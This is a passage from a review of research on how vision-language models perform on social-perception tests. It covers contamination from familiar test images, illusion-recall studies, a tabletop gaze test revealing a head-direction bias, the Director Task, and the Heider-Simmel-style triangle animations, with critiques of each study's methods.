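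In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) used seven of the original cards to collect 63 stories from each of 15 models. Four of the models, in separate runs, graded the stories from 1 to 7 on eight scales, including one for understanding why people act as they do. GPT-5's stories averaged 6.7 across the scales, and Llama-3.2-90B's averaged 5.1. The paper concludes that all the models understand relations between people very well.

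That conclusion is premature because Dzega and colleagues didn't check whether the models knew the cards, though they suggest comparing the original cards with newly generated ones. The grading is also a problem because all four graders marked their own stories along with everyone else's. Dzega and colleagues chose these graders because their marks agreed fairly well with experts' marks on 90 sample stories, but those stories come from existing scoring guidelines, which might also be in the training data.

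In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether Google's Gemini recognized one of the original cards. They showed it the card and asked where the picture came from, what story went with it, and when and why it was made, which nobody could work out from the image alone. In the reply they reproduce, Gemini correctly identified the picture as Card 12F and listed the usual interpretations, for instance that the old woman is the young woman's future self.

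This is decent evidence that a Gemini model could identify one card. It is weak evidence for the broader claim that current models have most likely trained on the standard cards, because it consists of a single reply from an unspecified version of Gemini. The reply also mentions GenPT, the new test introduced in the paper. The chat therefore probably had access to other information about the project, and Gemini may have inferred from it what sort of picture to expect.

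Wang and colleagues replaced the cards with 28 newly generated scenes for their own test. But they compared the results with questionnaires rather than with results from the original cards, so we still don't know how much recognizing a card improves a model's story.

### What illusions reveal about recall

Optical illusions allow the clearest experiments on recall, though they aren't social tasks. The experimenter knows the exact answer and can change it by redrawing a line. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. A model that answers "they are the same size" may have compared the circles or recognized the figure from training.

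Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, altered ten famous illusions so that they no longer fool anyone. In one, the lines look unequal because they are unequal. In another, the picture that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit is now plainly a duck. In December 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of the altered pictures as the original illusions. They did worse when the question began "In the following visual illusion". This is the same mistake as answering "chocolate" when the bag is transparent. However, the three models also reported illusions in some very simple pictures that Ullman included only as controls, so they may have been reacting to the style of the question as well as to the famous figures.

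Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built a more careful version, called VI-Probe, from 27 illusions. Each has a classic form, in which the two circles or lines really are equal, and altered forms, in which they really differ by various amounts. Both also have matched controls, which leave out the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. (Some of the illusions concern brightness or angles instead of size.)

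In VI-Probe, a model answers two opposite questions about each picture, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" Consistency is how often the two answers are opposites, whether or not they are right, and fixation is how often they are identical, such as "no" to both. Accuracy is how often both answers are right, so guessing would score 25%. Across all the kinds of picture, GPT-5 was 92% consistent but only 61% accurate, so most of its errors were pairs of opposite answers that were both wrong.

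The last measure, the illusion multiplier, compares two drops in accuracy:

multiplier = (classic illusion − altered illusion) ÷ (classic control − altered control)

Sun and colleagues ignore minus signs in both drops. A value well above 1 means altering the picture does more damage when the famous figure is present. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 15 models, all released in 2025.

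| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Classic control | Altered control | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 answered "the same" almost regardless of the picture, so a test with only the classic illusions would have made it look like the best observer of the five models. It noticed about half of the real differences when the surrounding elements were removed, and hardly any when they were present. This is good evidence of recall, with two reservations. Removing the surrounding elements also makes the picture less cluttered, so the controls are easier for reasons unrelated to memory. Some of the differences are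 also smaller than people can reliably see, which may partly explain why the models had so much trouble even with the altered controls.

The multiplier is also easy to misread on its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both have low multipliers, but Haiku did about equally well on classic and altered illusions, while Qwen was bad at noticing real differences anywhere.

Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its score on altered size illusions by 64 percentage points but lowered its score on the classic ones by 84. Sun and colleagues take the gain to mean that GPT-5 can detect the differences once it stops relying on memory. It seems at least as likely that GPT-5 switched its default answer from "the same" to "different", because a model that compared the pictures more carefully should have done well on both kinds.

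In a newer study, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) found both recall and sensitivity to the picture in the same models. Watanabe made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The set includes the illusions, controls and reversed versions. For illusions with two sides to compare, the reversal makes the other line or circle look bigger, so a model that always picks the same side can't do well on both versions.

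Watanabe asked which side looks bigger and counted how often the models picked the side that people would, excluding answers of "same". A model that always picked the same side would score 50%. Sonnet, allowed to think step by step, scored 85% even when the prompt had just given the true answer, so its answers clearly depended on how Watanabe had drawn the picture.

For some other illusions, the models reported the usual effect even in control versions that don't produce it. The Ouchi pattern seems to shimmer because its parts run in different directions. Watanabe's control version lacks that difference and doesn't shimmer, but the models almost always answered that it did. They also nearly always found a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure that doesn't produce one. In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking began with the illusion's name and its typical answer.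 The drawings were new, so the models can't have memorized them. They recognized the type of figure and gave its usual answer.

Even the 85% doesn't prove that Sonnet sees illusions as people do. A model trained on text saying that a line with outward-pointing fins looks longer can apply that rule to any new drawing, and Watanabe accepts that the data can't distinguish the two explanations. When Watanabe asked about the actual sizes, Sonnet almost never gave the illusory answer, but "the same" is also the textbook answer. Sonnet detected nearly all real differences of 10%, but these appeared only in the controls, so the study doesn't repeat VI-Probe's hardest test, which is whether a model detects a real difference inside a famous figure.

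### Ways to detect familiarity

The easiest check is to compare the date of the pictures with the end of the model's training data. Pictures can be online for years before the paper about them appears, as the actors' photographs were. Even a reliable date only rules out training on those exact images. Watanabe's models had certainly not trained on the new drawings, but they still gave stock answers to some of them.

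Recall questions, like the ones about Card 12F, can show that a model recognizes a picture, but not that it used this knowledge when it answered the test. A model that fails to name the source may still have trained on the picture, and one that names it correctly could be guessing from the style. A better version would mix the real cards with new ones in the same style and check whether the model also reports recognizing the new ones.

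Altering the pictures tests whether familiarity affects the answers, but it may also make the pictures harder, as turning faces upside down does. Matched controls help with this, but VI-Probe shows that it is hard to remove a familiar figure without changing anything else.

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, tried to solve this by making altered pictures that are no harder than the originals. Their method, semantic perturbation, uses an image generator to change a picture's meaning but keep its layout. For example, it changes a speed limit sign from 35 to 45, so that a different option is correct. To test the method, they deliberately trained two open models on the test questions. On one test, the ordinary version of LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 38% on the original pictures and 69% on the altered ones, partly because the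 edits often made the important detail clearer. After one pass of training on the test, it scored 53% on the originals but only 44% on the altered pictures. The most heavily contaminated version of Qwen2-VL-7B scored 99% on the originals and 56% on the altered pictures.

They also tried the method on a more realistic case, mixing the test questions into a much larger training set and training LLaVA on it once. Its score fell by just 1.8 percentage points, or eight questions out of 440. The score on the original pictures hadn't risen either, so there was little contamination to find, but a drop of that size could easily occur by chance in a real test of an unfamiliar model. The method can also miss contamination when the edited picture no longer looks much like the original.

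Another comparison used a text-only control, in which the model gets the questions and answer options but no picture. If the score without pictures goes up after training, the model has probably memorized some answers. This check worked for most of the contaminated models but failed for one heavily contaminated version of LLaVA, whose score without pictures fell from 19% to 9% after the extra training. The check also requires a clean copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders don't have for a model like GPT-5.

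Semantic perturbation would be harder to use on social pictures. Anyone can check that an edited sign now reads 45, but if a generator turns a worried face into a relaxed one, people have to judge the new face to establish the right answer and confirm that it is no harder to read than the old one. Without that second check, the method can wrongly label a model as contaminated. For example, applied to upside-down faces, its rule would label GPT-4o as contaminated on the multiracial eyes test, even though the model had probably never seen the answers.

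Some researchers who study gaze have avoided much of this problem by taking new photographs, whereas in tests based on films and games, models may recall the plots. But new pictures can soon become public too. Wang and colleagues have already posted their generated picture cards online, with a request that nobody train on them.

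## New photographs that separate eye direction from head direction

In 2025 and 2026, a team of researchers ran a full-scale tabletop gaze test. They took 1,360 photographs of an actor behind a table looking at one of two, three or four objects, such as a kettle, some tulips and a bunny, and asked models which object he was looking at.

The most important variable was the direction of his head. In the congruent photographs, he turned his head towards the object he was looking at. In the incongruent ones, his head pointed at one object and his eyes at another. In the natural ones, he held his head however he liked. The shortcut of following the head leads to the wrong answer only in the incongruent photographs.

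The researchers wanted real photographs that did not resemble typical training images and contained almost no context. A model might fail on drawn or computer-generated eyes for reasons unrelated to real people. It might succeed on a familiar kind of picture by recalling what captions usually say. It could also guess from context, but a bare table gives no reason to expect a man to look at the kettle rather than the tulips.

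This design reflects an argument for testing a core ability first. People use gaze to work out what someone wants, knows or means by "that one". If a model can't tell where a person is looking in a clear photograph with four possible answers, its right answers to harder social questions probably come from something else, such as the setting. The researchers suggest teaching models to read gaze from visual evidence alone, and only then training them to combine it with context or take another person's perspective. The argument is convincing as a way of explaining scores but less so as a plan for building useful systems, since a model that never reads eyes could still do well wherever people turn their heads fully.

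### Scores by number of objects

The team began with 900 pilot photographs of two actresses. Fifty-nine people each saw 45 of them. Overall, they chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with about 42% expected from guessing. Of 111 vision-language models, 94 did not do significantly better than guessing.

The researchers then used the main set to test a few of the better models, some newer ones, and two systems with special training in gaze. For one of these, *Gaze-LLE*, Ryan, Bati and colleagues (2024) attached a small gaze-finding component to a general image-recognition model and trained it on labeled photographs. The other, Moondream2, is a small vision-language model with a built-in gaze function. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the natural photographs, except for the human scores, which come from the pilot.

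| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| Gaze-LLE (2024) | 78 | 67 | 47 |
| Moondream2 (2025) | 78 | 58 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 64 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 65 | 41 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (2025) | 59 | 39 | 28 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

GPT-5.2 was only six percentage points above guessing with four objects, and hardly better than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older.

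### Using only the head, or using the eyes weakly

A low score doesn't show what a model is doing wrong, so the researchers compared photographs in which only the actor's eyes moved, while his head, the objects and the camera angle stayed the same. Suppose his head points at the kettle throughout. A model that uses only head direction will answer "kettle" every time. A model that also uses the eyes a little will give that answer less often as the eyes move farther from the kettle. A model might also read both directions well but pick at random which one "looking at" refers to. In that case, "kettle" answers should drop as soon as the eyes leave the kettle, but shouldn't drop further as the eyes move farther away.

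GPT-5.2 gave the same answer to every photograph in such a set 58% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance. In half of those cases, it chose the object that the head was facing. In the other half, it chose another object, perhaps because it misjudged the head's direction or favored one of the options. It therefore often ignored the eyes without following the head accurately either, which fits its scores. It got 45% right when head and eyes agreed, which is poor for a task that the head alone can solve, and 28% when they disagreed.

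The researchers also analyzed answers to incongruent photographs with three or four objects, counting only those that named the object the head faced or the object the eyes were directed at. GPT-5.2 chose the object the head faced 62% of the time when the objects were far apart and 52% when they were close together.

They concluded that GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL-30B and Gaze-LLE use only the head, while GPT-4o, Moondream2 and another open model, InternLM-XComposer2, use mainly the head and the eyes a little. For example, GPT-4o chose the object the head faced less often as the eyes pointed farther away from it. This also counts against the idea that GPT-4o read both directions correctly and then picked one at random.

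There is some evidence that GPT-5.2 used more than head direction. At the widest spacing, its answers moved away from the object the head faced as the eyes did (p = .028). Averaged over all the spacings, the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .054), so the researchers counted it as absent. Like people, but unlike the other general models in the main study, GPT-5.2 also did worse on photographs taken from the side. Differences between eye positions are harder to see from the side, so GPT-5.2 may have been using the eyes slightly, or it may just be bad at judging directions in depth from that angle. Either way, the eyes influenced its answers too little to help much.

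All the systems in the main study did worse when the objects were closer together, even after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of guessing. This is evidence that the systems used the layout of the picture. A model that estimates a direction and looks for an object along it should do worse with closer objects, since a small error in the angle lands on the neighboring object. If a model instead matched each photograph to similar ones in its training data and named whatever people tend to look at in those, it would have no particular reason to do worse when the same kettle and tulips stood closer together in the same setting. The result isn't evidence that the systems used the eyes, because a direction estimated from the head would produce the same effect.

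### Human-level scores on internet photographs

Gaze-LLE and Moondream2 had performed much better on GazeFollow, the standard test of this ability. Recasens, Khosla and colleagues introduced it in *Where are they looking?* (2015), assembling it from six existing collections of images that show people in everyday activities. Crowd workers marked the point where they thought each person was looking, and the researchers collected ten marks for each of the 4,782 people in the test set. A system's error is the distance between its predicted point and the average of those marks, with the image's width and height each scaled to 1.

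One human annotator has an average error of 0.096 on this measure. Ryan and colleagues report 0.099 for the larger version of Gaze-LLE. Moondream's *announcing gaze detection* reports 0.103 for its own model and describes it as "about as good as asking a human to do it". But with four objects on a table, Gaze-LLE chose correctly 47% of the time, Moondream's model 41%, and people 76%.

Part of the explanation is that the people who marked the GazeFollow pictures had no more information than the systems do. If they assume that a man holding a book is reading it, a system that makes the same assumption gets full credit, even if he was looking past the book at the television. A human-level score means a system agrees with the annotators about as well as another annotator would. In the tabletop photographs, the right answer is where the actor really looked. Ryan and colleagues had already seen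 this difference. Without further training, Gaze-LLE had an error of about 0.10 on two other sets of annotated video frames, but 0.175 on pictures of people in a shop who had been told to look at particular products. They attribute the higher error partly to the instructed targets and partly to the shoppers rarely facing the camera.

Guessing from context also improves scores on GazeFollow. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Gaze Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models for Gaze Following*, found that Gaze-LLE's worst errors often landed on an object that someone was handling, even when the person whose gaze was being predicted was looking the opposite way. They asked a vision-language model which parts of each picture would plausibly attract that person's attention, then split the test according to whether the annotators' marks fell there. Gaze-LLE's average error was 0.083 when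 the target was a plausible object and 0.152 when it wasn't. Every other system they tried showed a similar gap. They give no human scores for the two groups, and people may also find implausible targets harder, so some of the gap could reflect difficulty rather than a shortcut. But when they trained a version of Gaze-LLE with a penalty for looking for evidence outside the person's line of sight, its error on implausible targets fell to 0.135, which suggests the original system was neglecting information about direction in the pictures.

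GazeFollow also doesn't require anyone to read eyes. Recasens and colleagues mention that their 2015 system gave reliable results even when only the back of a person's head was visible. Answers on GazeFollow can also be less precise. An error of a tenth of the picture matches human accuracy there, but on a crowded table it could easily mean picking the kettle instead of the tulips.

Only specialised systems show the contrast between human-level and poor performance. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models on the first 1,000 test items from GazeFollow. GPT-5.4 Thinking had an average error of 0.164 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.131, so both were well behind a human annotator on internet photographs too. The models had to answer in coordinates, a demand that the multiple-choice tabletop test avoids. They came closer to the best specialised system at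 judging whether two people in a television show were looking at each other. The paper suggests that general knowledge of social situations may help there, but didn't test this.

### What extra training changes

The tabletop researchers think the main cause of the head bias is training data. They argue that few training pictures show the eyes clearly, and even fewer show the eyes and head pointing in different directions. As a first test, they combined the pilot and main photographs, trained a smaller version of Gaze-LLE on 70% of them, and tested it on another 20%.

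| Photographs | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 62.82% | 70.00% |
| Natural | 65.22% | 76.81% |
| Incongruent | 15.65% | 34.15% |

Gaze-LLE's first score on the incongruent photographs is below chance, as expected from a system that follows the head to the wrong object. Its score improved much more on these photographs than on the congruent ones. The architecture stayed the same, so it can't be what forces Gaze-LLE to follow heads so closely.

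But 34% is still a low score, and it may overstate how well the system would do with new people and places. The researchers split the photographs at random, so the test pictures show the same three people, the same rooms and many of the same objects as the training pictures. The system scored about 98% on the training photographs, so it mostly memorized them and only partly learned a skill that carries over to new ones. The experiment shows that counterexamples reduce the bias, but not that a shortage of them on the internet caused it.

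*Gaze4HRI* (Sezer, Küçük and colleagues, 2026), a study from a robotics laboratory, provides better evidence about the effect of training data. It recorded 52 people looking at points on a table or at a moving camera, and used motion capture to measure their true gaze direction. It then tested systems that estimate this direction from a cropped face, including two versions of one called PureGaze that differed only in their training data. The version trained on laboratory photographs of 110 people, with heads and eyes at extreme angles, was off by 10 to 12 degrees on average at four levels of lighting. The version trained on everyday video of 238 people was off by 15 to 18 degrees. The laboratory-trained version also handled conflicts between head and eye direction, and failed only when people looked steeply downward, where every other system failed too. The laboratory photographs were more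 useful than the everyday video because they were staged to include combinations of head and eye direction that such video seldom contains.

General models also improve with gaze training. *VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) turned GazeFollow's annotations into about 470,000 training questions and answers. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on them cut its error in naming the direction of someone's gaze by 84%. This supports the view that ordinary training doesn't teach the task. However, the test questions also came from GazeFollow, so the model could have learned the annotators' habits and what people usually look at, along with anything it learned about eyes.

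### Objections to the tabletop test

The comparison with people is less direct than it looks in the first table. People saw the pilot photographs, which show two actresses, while most of the model scores come from photographs of one actor. The researchers say the two sets are about equally hard. GPT-4o scored similarly on both, but a model close to guessing would do that even if one set were much easier. Gaze-LLE, a better check, scored 64% on the pilot photographs in the held-out test and 65% on the natural ones before its extra training. A larger problem is that nobody tested people on the incongruent photographs. People might also be biased towards the head's direction, so there is no way to tell how much of the models' head bias is specific to models.

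Small or blurry eyes alone don't explain the result. People and models saw the pilot photographs at the same resolution, 448 by 448 pixels. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 larger versions of 100 of the main photographs, its accuracy fell from 39% to 34% at twice the width and returned to 39% at a slightly larger size.

They also consider whether models lose detail by cutting pictures into small patches before processing them, and reply that Gaze-LLE has the head bias too. That doesn't rule out the explanation, because Gaze-LLE, as Ryan and colleagues describe it, also cuts its pictures into patches, each 14 pixels across. The eyes of a man behind a table might fit into one or two of them.

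Models may also identify where the man is looking but fail to match the names to the objects. The researchers point out that a related Moondream model put a named object in the wrong place only 25 times in 8,000, but they measured this in one small model, not in GPT-5.2. In a more relevant check, they listed the objects from left to right in the question. GPT-5.2 improved by only two percentage points and GPT-4o by 1.5, so matching names to objects wasn't the main difficulty.

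The instructions are a more serious concern. Some versions of the question included instructions to find the face, then the eyes, and then trace the line of sight. These made no significant difference, except for a gain of less than one point for InternLM-XComposer2. But every version in the main study also said there was no need to report intermediate reasoning and asked for a letter straight away, so models given the steps had no room to write them out.

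In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang and colleagues measured how far Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on GazeFollow were from the right direction. With a plain question, it was off by 48.5 degrees, about the same as Recasens and colleagues got by always pointing at the middle of the picture. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the error to 36.2 degrees, a list of things to consider reduced it to 33.5, and two worked examples reduced it to 30.7. A human annotator is off by 11 degrees. The tabletop scores therefore probably understate what some models can do with time to reason. But reasoning wouldn't necessarily cure the head bias, because a model that thought harder about the head and still ignored the eyes would improve on the congruent photographs and get worse on the incongruent ones.

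The main study used only one actor, whose eyes may be unusually hard to read. The researchers kept to one person deliberately, because varying the person too would have made the effects of head and eye direction harder to detect. They saw no large differences between the actor and the two actresses, but three people is still a very small sample, and Brunswik's complaint about studies with too few situations applies to it.

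Nobody knows how often people's eyes and heads point in directions this different in ordinary life. The researchers argue that small mismatches must be common, since moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head, and that English has a phrase for bigger ones, "sidelong glances". *Gaze-in-wild* (Kothari, Yang and colleagues, 2019) recorded people's eye and head movements during everyday activities. In some of its examples, a person's eyes are already fixed on a place while the head is still turning toward it, and a photograph taken at that moment would be incongruent. These examples show that mismatches occur naturally, but not how frequent or how large they are. Without those figures, we can't use GPT-5.2's score of 28% on incongruent photographs to estimate how often it would be wrong in a kitchen or a meeting.

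### Whether unfamiliar pictures remove a confound or add one

The oddness of the tabletop photographs prevents recall but may also lower the models' scores. This could explain part of the gap between models and people, because people have sat across a table from someone thousands of times and the scene is much less strange to them than to a model trained on posted pictures. GPT-5.2's 45% on the congruent photographs would fit a general difficulty with the material, and Gaze-LLE's improvement on the natural photographs after extra training could come partly from adapting to the rooms and the table. A decorated wall made no detectable difference compared with a bare one, and a cluttered office behind some of the pilot photographs didn't seem to matter either. But changing the background didn't remove the oddness, because every photograph still showed someone staring at an object for no reason.

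The comparison between congruent and incongruent photographs is much safer. Both kinds have the same actor, rooms and objects, so the strangeness of the scene can't explain why Gaze-LLE scored 63% on congruent photographs and 16% on incongruent ones. The only unfamiliar difference is that the head and eyes face different ways in the incongruent photographs. If that combination is rare in training data, its rarity is a plausible cause of the head bias rather than an alternative explanation for the gap in scores.

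Staging the same conflicts between eye and head direction in a furnished kitchen, with people cooking and looking at unpredictable things on request, would settle the rest. If models did much better there with the same angles and number of objects, the bare table would have contributed to their errors. If they still followed head direction, the tabletop result would apply to at least one kind of ordinary scene.

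## Simple tabletop scenes and moving shapes

Following someone's gaze is most useful when it helps reveal what they mean. The Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues described in 2000, tests this with a few simple objects.

Suppose a small, a medium and a large block are on a table. You sit on one side, and a person called the director sits on the other. A partition hides the large block from the director, but you can see all three. The director says, "Move the largest block to the right." Since the director can't see the large block, "the largest block" must mean the medium one. If you move the large block, you make an egocentric error.

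Adults often make this error even though experimenters prepare them well. In a version described in *Seeing Through Other Eyes*, participants first see the shelves from the director's side and learn that the director can't see into the covered compartments. According to *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, Keysar's team also had participants hide the competing object in an opaque bag themselves and swap roles with the director during practice, but neither measure reduced the errors.

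### Nine models and twelve scenes

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on twelve computer-drawn scenes like this one. The models were right 71.3% of the time about which blocks the director could see. In a separate prompt, without step-by-step reasoning, they chose the right block to move 12.0% of the time and the hidden block 77.8% of the time. Picking at random among the three blocks would be right a third of the time, so the models weren't guessing. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the right block in all twelve scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none. As in the SimpleToM stories, most models could tell what someone was aware of but didn't act on it.

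To check whether the models had misread the blocks or the instruction, Zhang and colleagues removed the partition or moved the director to the model's side of the table. The largest (or smallest) block in the model's view was now the right answer. All seven retested models got at least 11 of 12 right, not counting "cyan" for blue as an error. The models could therefore identify the blocks and apply the word "largest". But a model that always picks the most extreme block would also pass both controls, so they don't show why the models failed to account for the director's view. Adding a fourth block hardly changed the results, which suggests that keeping track of several objects wasn't the main difficulty.

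Some models did much better when a single prompt asked what the director could see and then which block to move. The average rose to 59.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from none right to all twelve, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 went from none to ten, but GPT-5.4 still got none. Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning rescued several models. But the extra question also hints that the director's view matters, which may explain the gain.

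To compare the models with people, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the share of correct moves from the share of correct answers about what the director sees. The models' average gap was 0.59. Earlier studies found gaps of about 0.44 for adults and between 0.59 and 0.72 for children and teenagers, so Zhang and colleagues liken the models' errors to children's.

The gap is a misleading measure. Kimi K2.6 was right about the director's view in five scenes but never moved the right block, which gives it a gap of 0.42, the closest of the nine models to the adult figure. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, so its gap is zero, which makes it look the least like an adult. Error rates are easier to interpret. In one earlier study, adults reached for the hidden object 24% of the time and children of about six 52% of the time. Most of the models did worse than both groups, although the people were reaching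 for objects rather than answering written questions.

### How the question changes the answer

A follow-up that shares three authors with the nine-model study found that asking about the director's view can also cause egocentric errors. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) drew 160 scenes with a number painted on each block. They tested ten models, the closed ones in September and October 2026, and let them all reason. The table shows how often six of the models chose the hidden block.

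| Model (all 2026) | Not asked what the director sees | Asked what the director sees | Asked, and told what the director knows and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | not tested |

GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable widely available model, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even when the prompt asked what the director could see.

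Most of the models that made these errors listed the visible blocks correctly and then chose the hidden one anyway. Researchers usually take this to mean that a model can identify what another person sees but can't use that information. Guo and colleagues think the models misinterpreted the request. The prompt ended with "Which number will you move?" After answering a question about the director's view, a model may interpret this one as being about its own view.

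Several comparisons support this. When the prompt asked which block the director *meant*, adding the question about the director's view raised choices of the hidden block by at most 3.6 percentage points. Asking how many blocks were on the table, instead of what the director could see, had little effect on the GPT models. In its written reasoning, Qwen settled on the largest block in its own view in 39% of replies when asked about the director's view and in 12% when not asked.

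The last column of the table shows the effect of adding one sentence, which told the models that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and so can't be referring to them. With this sentence, the models almost never chose the hidden block. Even so, the GPT models picked the right block only 53% to 96% of the time. In most of their remaining errors, they chose visible blocks with high numbers on them, as if "largest" meant the largest number. The numbers, which were there to identify the blocks, had become another confound.

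These errors matter in practice because a robot that misreads a request will move the wrong block, but they are weak evidence that a model can't take another person's view. The added sentence also helped the models far more than Keysar's reminders helped adults, so egocentric errors in models and people may have different causes.

Guo and colleagues can't say why the extra question helped in the earlier study and hurt in theirs, because the two studies differ in their models, labels, scenes and wording. They do show that a tester who asks about the director's view also needs to run the test without that question.

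Ambiguous wording probably doesn't explain every failure. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, used a grid of 16 compartments and told the models that the user wanted an item that the user could see. When the request described an item by its position, OpenAI's o3 (2025) was an estimated 97% accurate if no hidden object competed with the right one and 37% accurate if one did. The models did better when the grid was given as text instead of a picture, but the pattern was similar, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. The grid does add other demands, such as working out that the user's "leftmost" is the model's "rightmost".

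### Triangles that coax and mock

People attribute intentions even to shapes. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. According to *fog* (2026), a paper on generating such animations with code, participants described a story in which a big triangle bullies two smaller shapes.

The Frith-Happé animations are a test based on this idea. Each is a silent clip of about 20 seconds showing two triangles. In some clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In others, one chases or follows the other, or both drift at random. Participants describe what happens in their own words. Raters score each description from 0 to 5 for intention, which is how much deliberate and mental activity it attributes to the triangles. They also score it from 0 to 3 for appropriateness, which is how well it fits the events the animators had in mind.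 For example, "one triangle is coaxing the other out of a box" scores higher on intention than "the triangles move apart".

Zhang and colleagues gave twelve of these clips to the same nine models. The table shows the models' scores on the four clips about persuasion, mockery or deceit, along with their results on the Director Task. The human averages come from a 2002 study by Fulvia Castelli and colleagues.

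| | Right moves out of 12 | Right moves when also asked what the director sees | Intention (0–5) | Appropriateness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 12 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 8 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
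| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Non-autistic adults | | | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Autistic adults | | | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The human groups are reference data for interpreting the scores and do not show whether a model has any condition. Zhang and colleagues treated each pair of scores as a point on a graph and found that all nine models were closer to the autistic group's average than to the other group's. The models were on average 0.73 points from the autistic group's average and 2.13 from the other group's.

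This closeness is due almost entirely to low intention scores. The models' average was below the autistic group's for intention but above it for appropriateness, and Grok 4.3 was nearly two points from the nearer group. A model that describes the triangles in geometric terms will get a low score whether or not it could have given a more human description.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a model's theory of mind depends on the task, because for eight of the nine models, the nearest adult group on the triangles differed from the nearest group on the Director Task. That count is weak evidence because it relies on the gap measure, which ranks Gemini 3.0 Pro's perfect score as the least adult. The raw scores support the conclusion better. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on the triangles but moved no correct blocks on the Director Task until a prompt also asked what the director could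 see.

### Stills, reversed time and AI judges

People watch the triangles move, but the models got a single picture for each clip, a grid of 16 stills. Sudden starts and hesitations, which can make a triangle look alive, may be lost between stills more than a second apart. The format of the grid clearly affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues numbered the stills, five models attributed the most intention to the clips about persuasion or mockery, less to the chases and the least to random drifting. No model did so with unnumbered grids.

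They chose the grid after comparing formats on three clips with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can take real video. Scores from the grid were 86% similar to scores from video, but those from the same grid at a higher resolution were only 48% similar, so either the comparison was noisy or trivial changes in format have large effects.

The most revealing check reversed the order of the stills without telling the models. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 2.65 for intention and 1.08 for appropriateness in the normal order, and 2.56 and 1.06 in reverse. Played backwards, a triangle coaxing another out of a box should look more like one driving the other in. A model that had followed the story should have described different events, and its appropriateness score should have fallen. With only one still from the middle of each clip, the intention score was 1.96. The models probably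 got much of their score from the look of the scene rather than the order of events. The reversed and single-still versions were each run only once, compared with three times for the normal order, and the study didn't test people on reversed grids.

Familiarity with the clips might explain this result. They have circulated for more than twenty years, and papers about them reprint participants' descriptions. A model that recognizes two triangles and a box could supply a typical description regardless of the order of the stills. Familiarity would tend to raise scores, so it can't easily explain the low scores, but it makes the higher ones harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the models whether they recognized the clips.

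Human raters scored the descriptions behind the human averages, whereas three AI models scored the models' descriptions, which no human rated. Zhang and colleagues checked these AI judges on 14 examples with known scores, and all three came within half a point of the right ranges. But nine of the examples are from the scoring guide itself and the other five are transcripts from the 2002 paper, so this result is limited evidence that the judges would agree with people about new descriptions.

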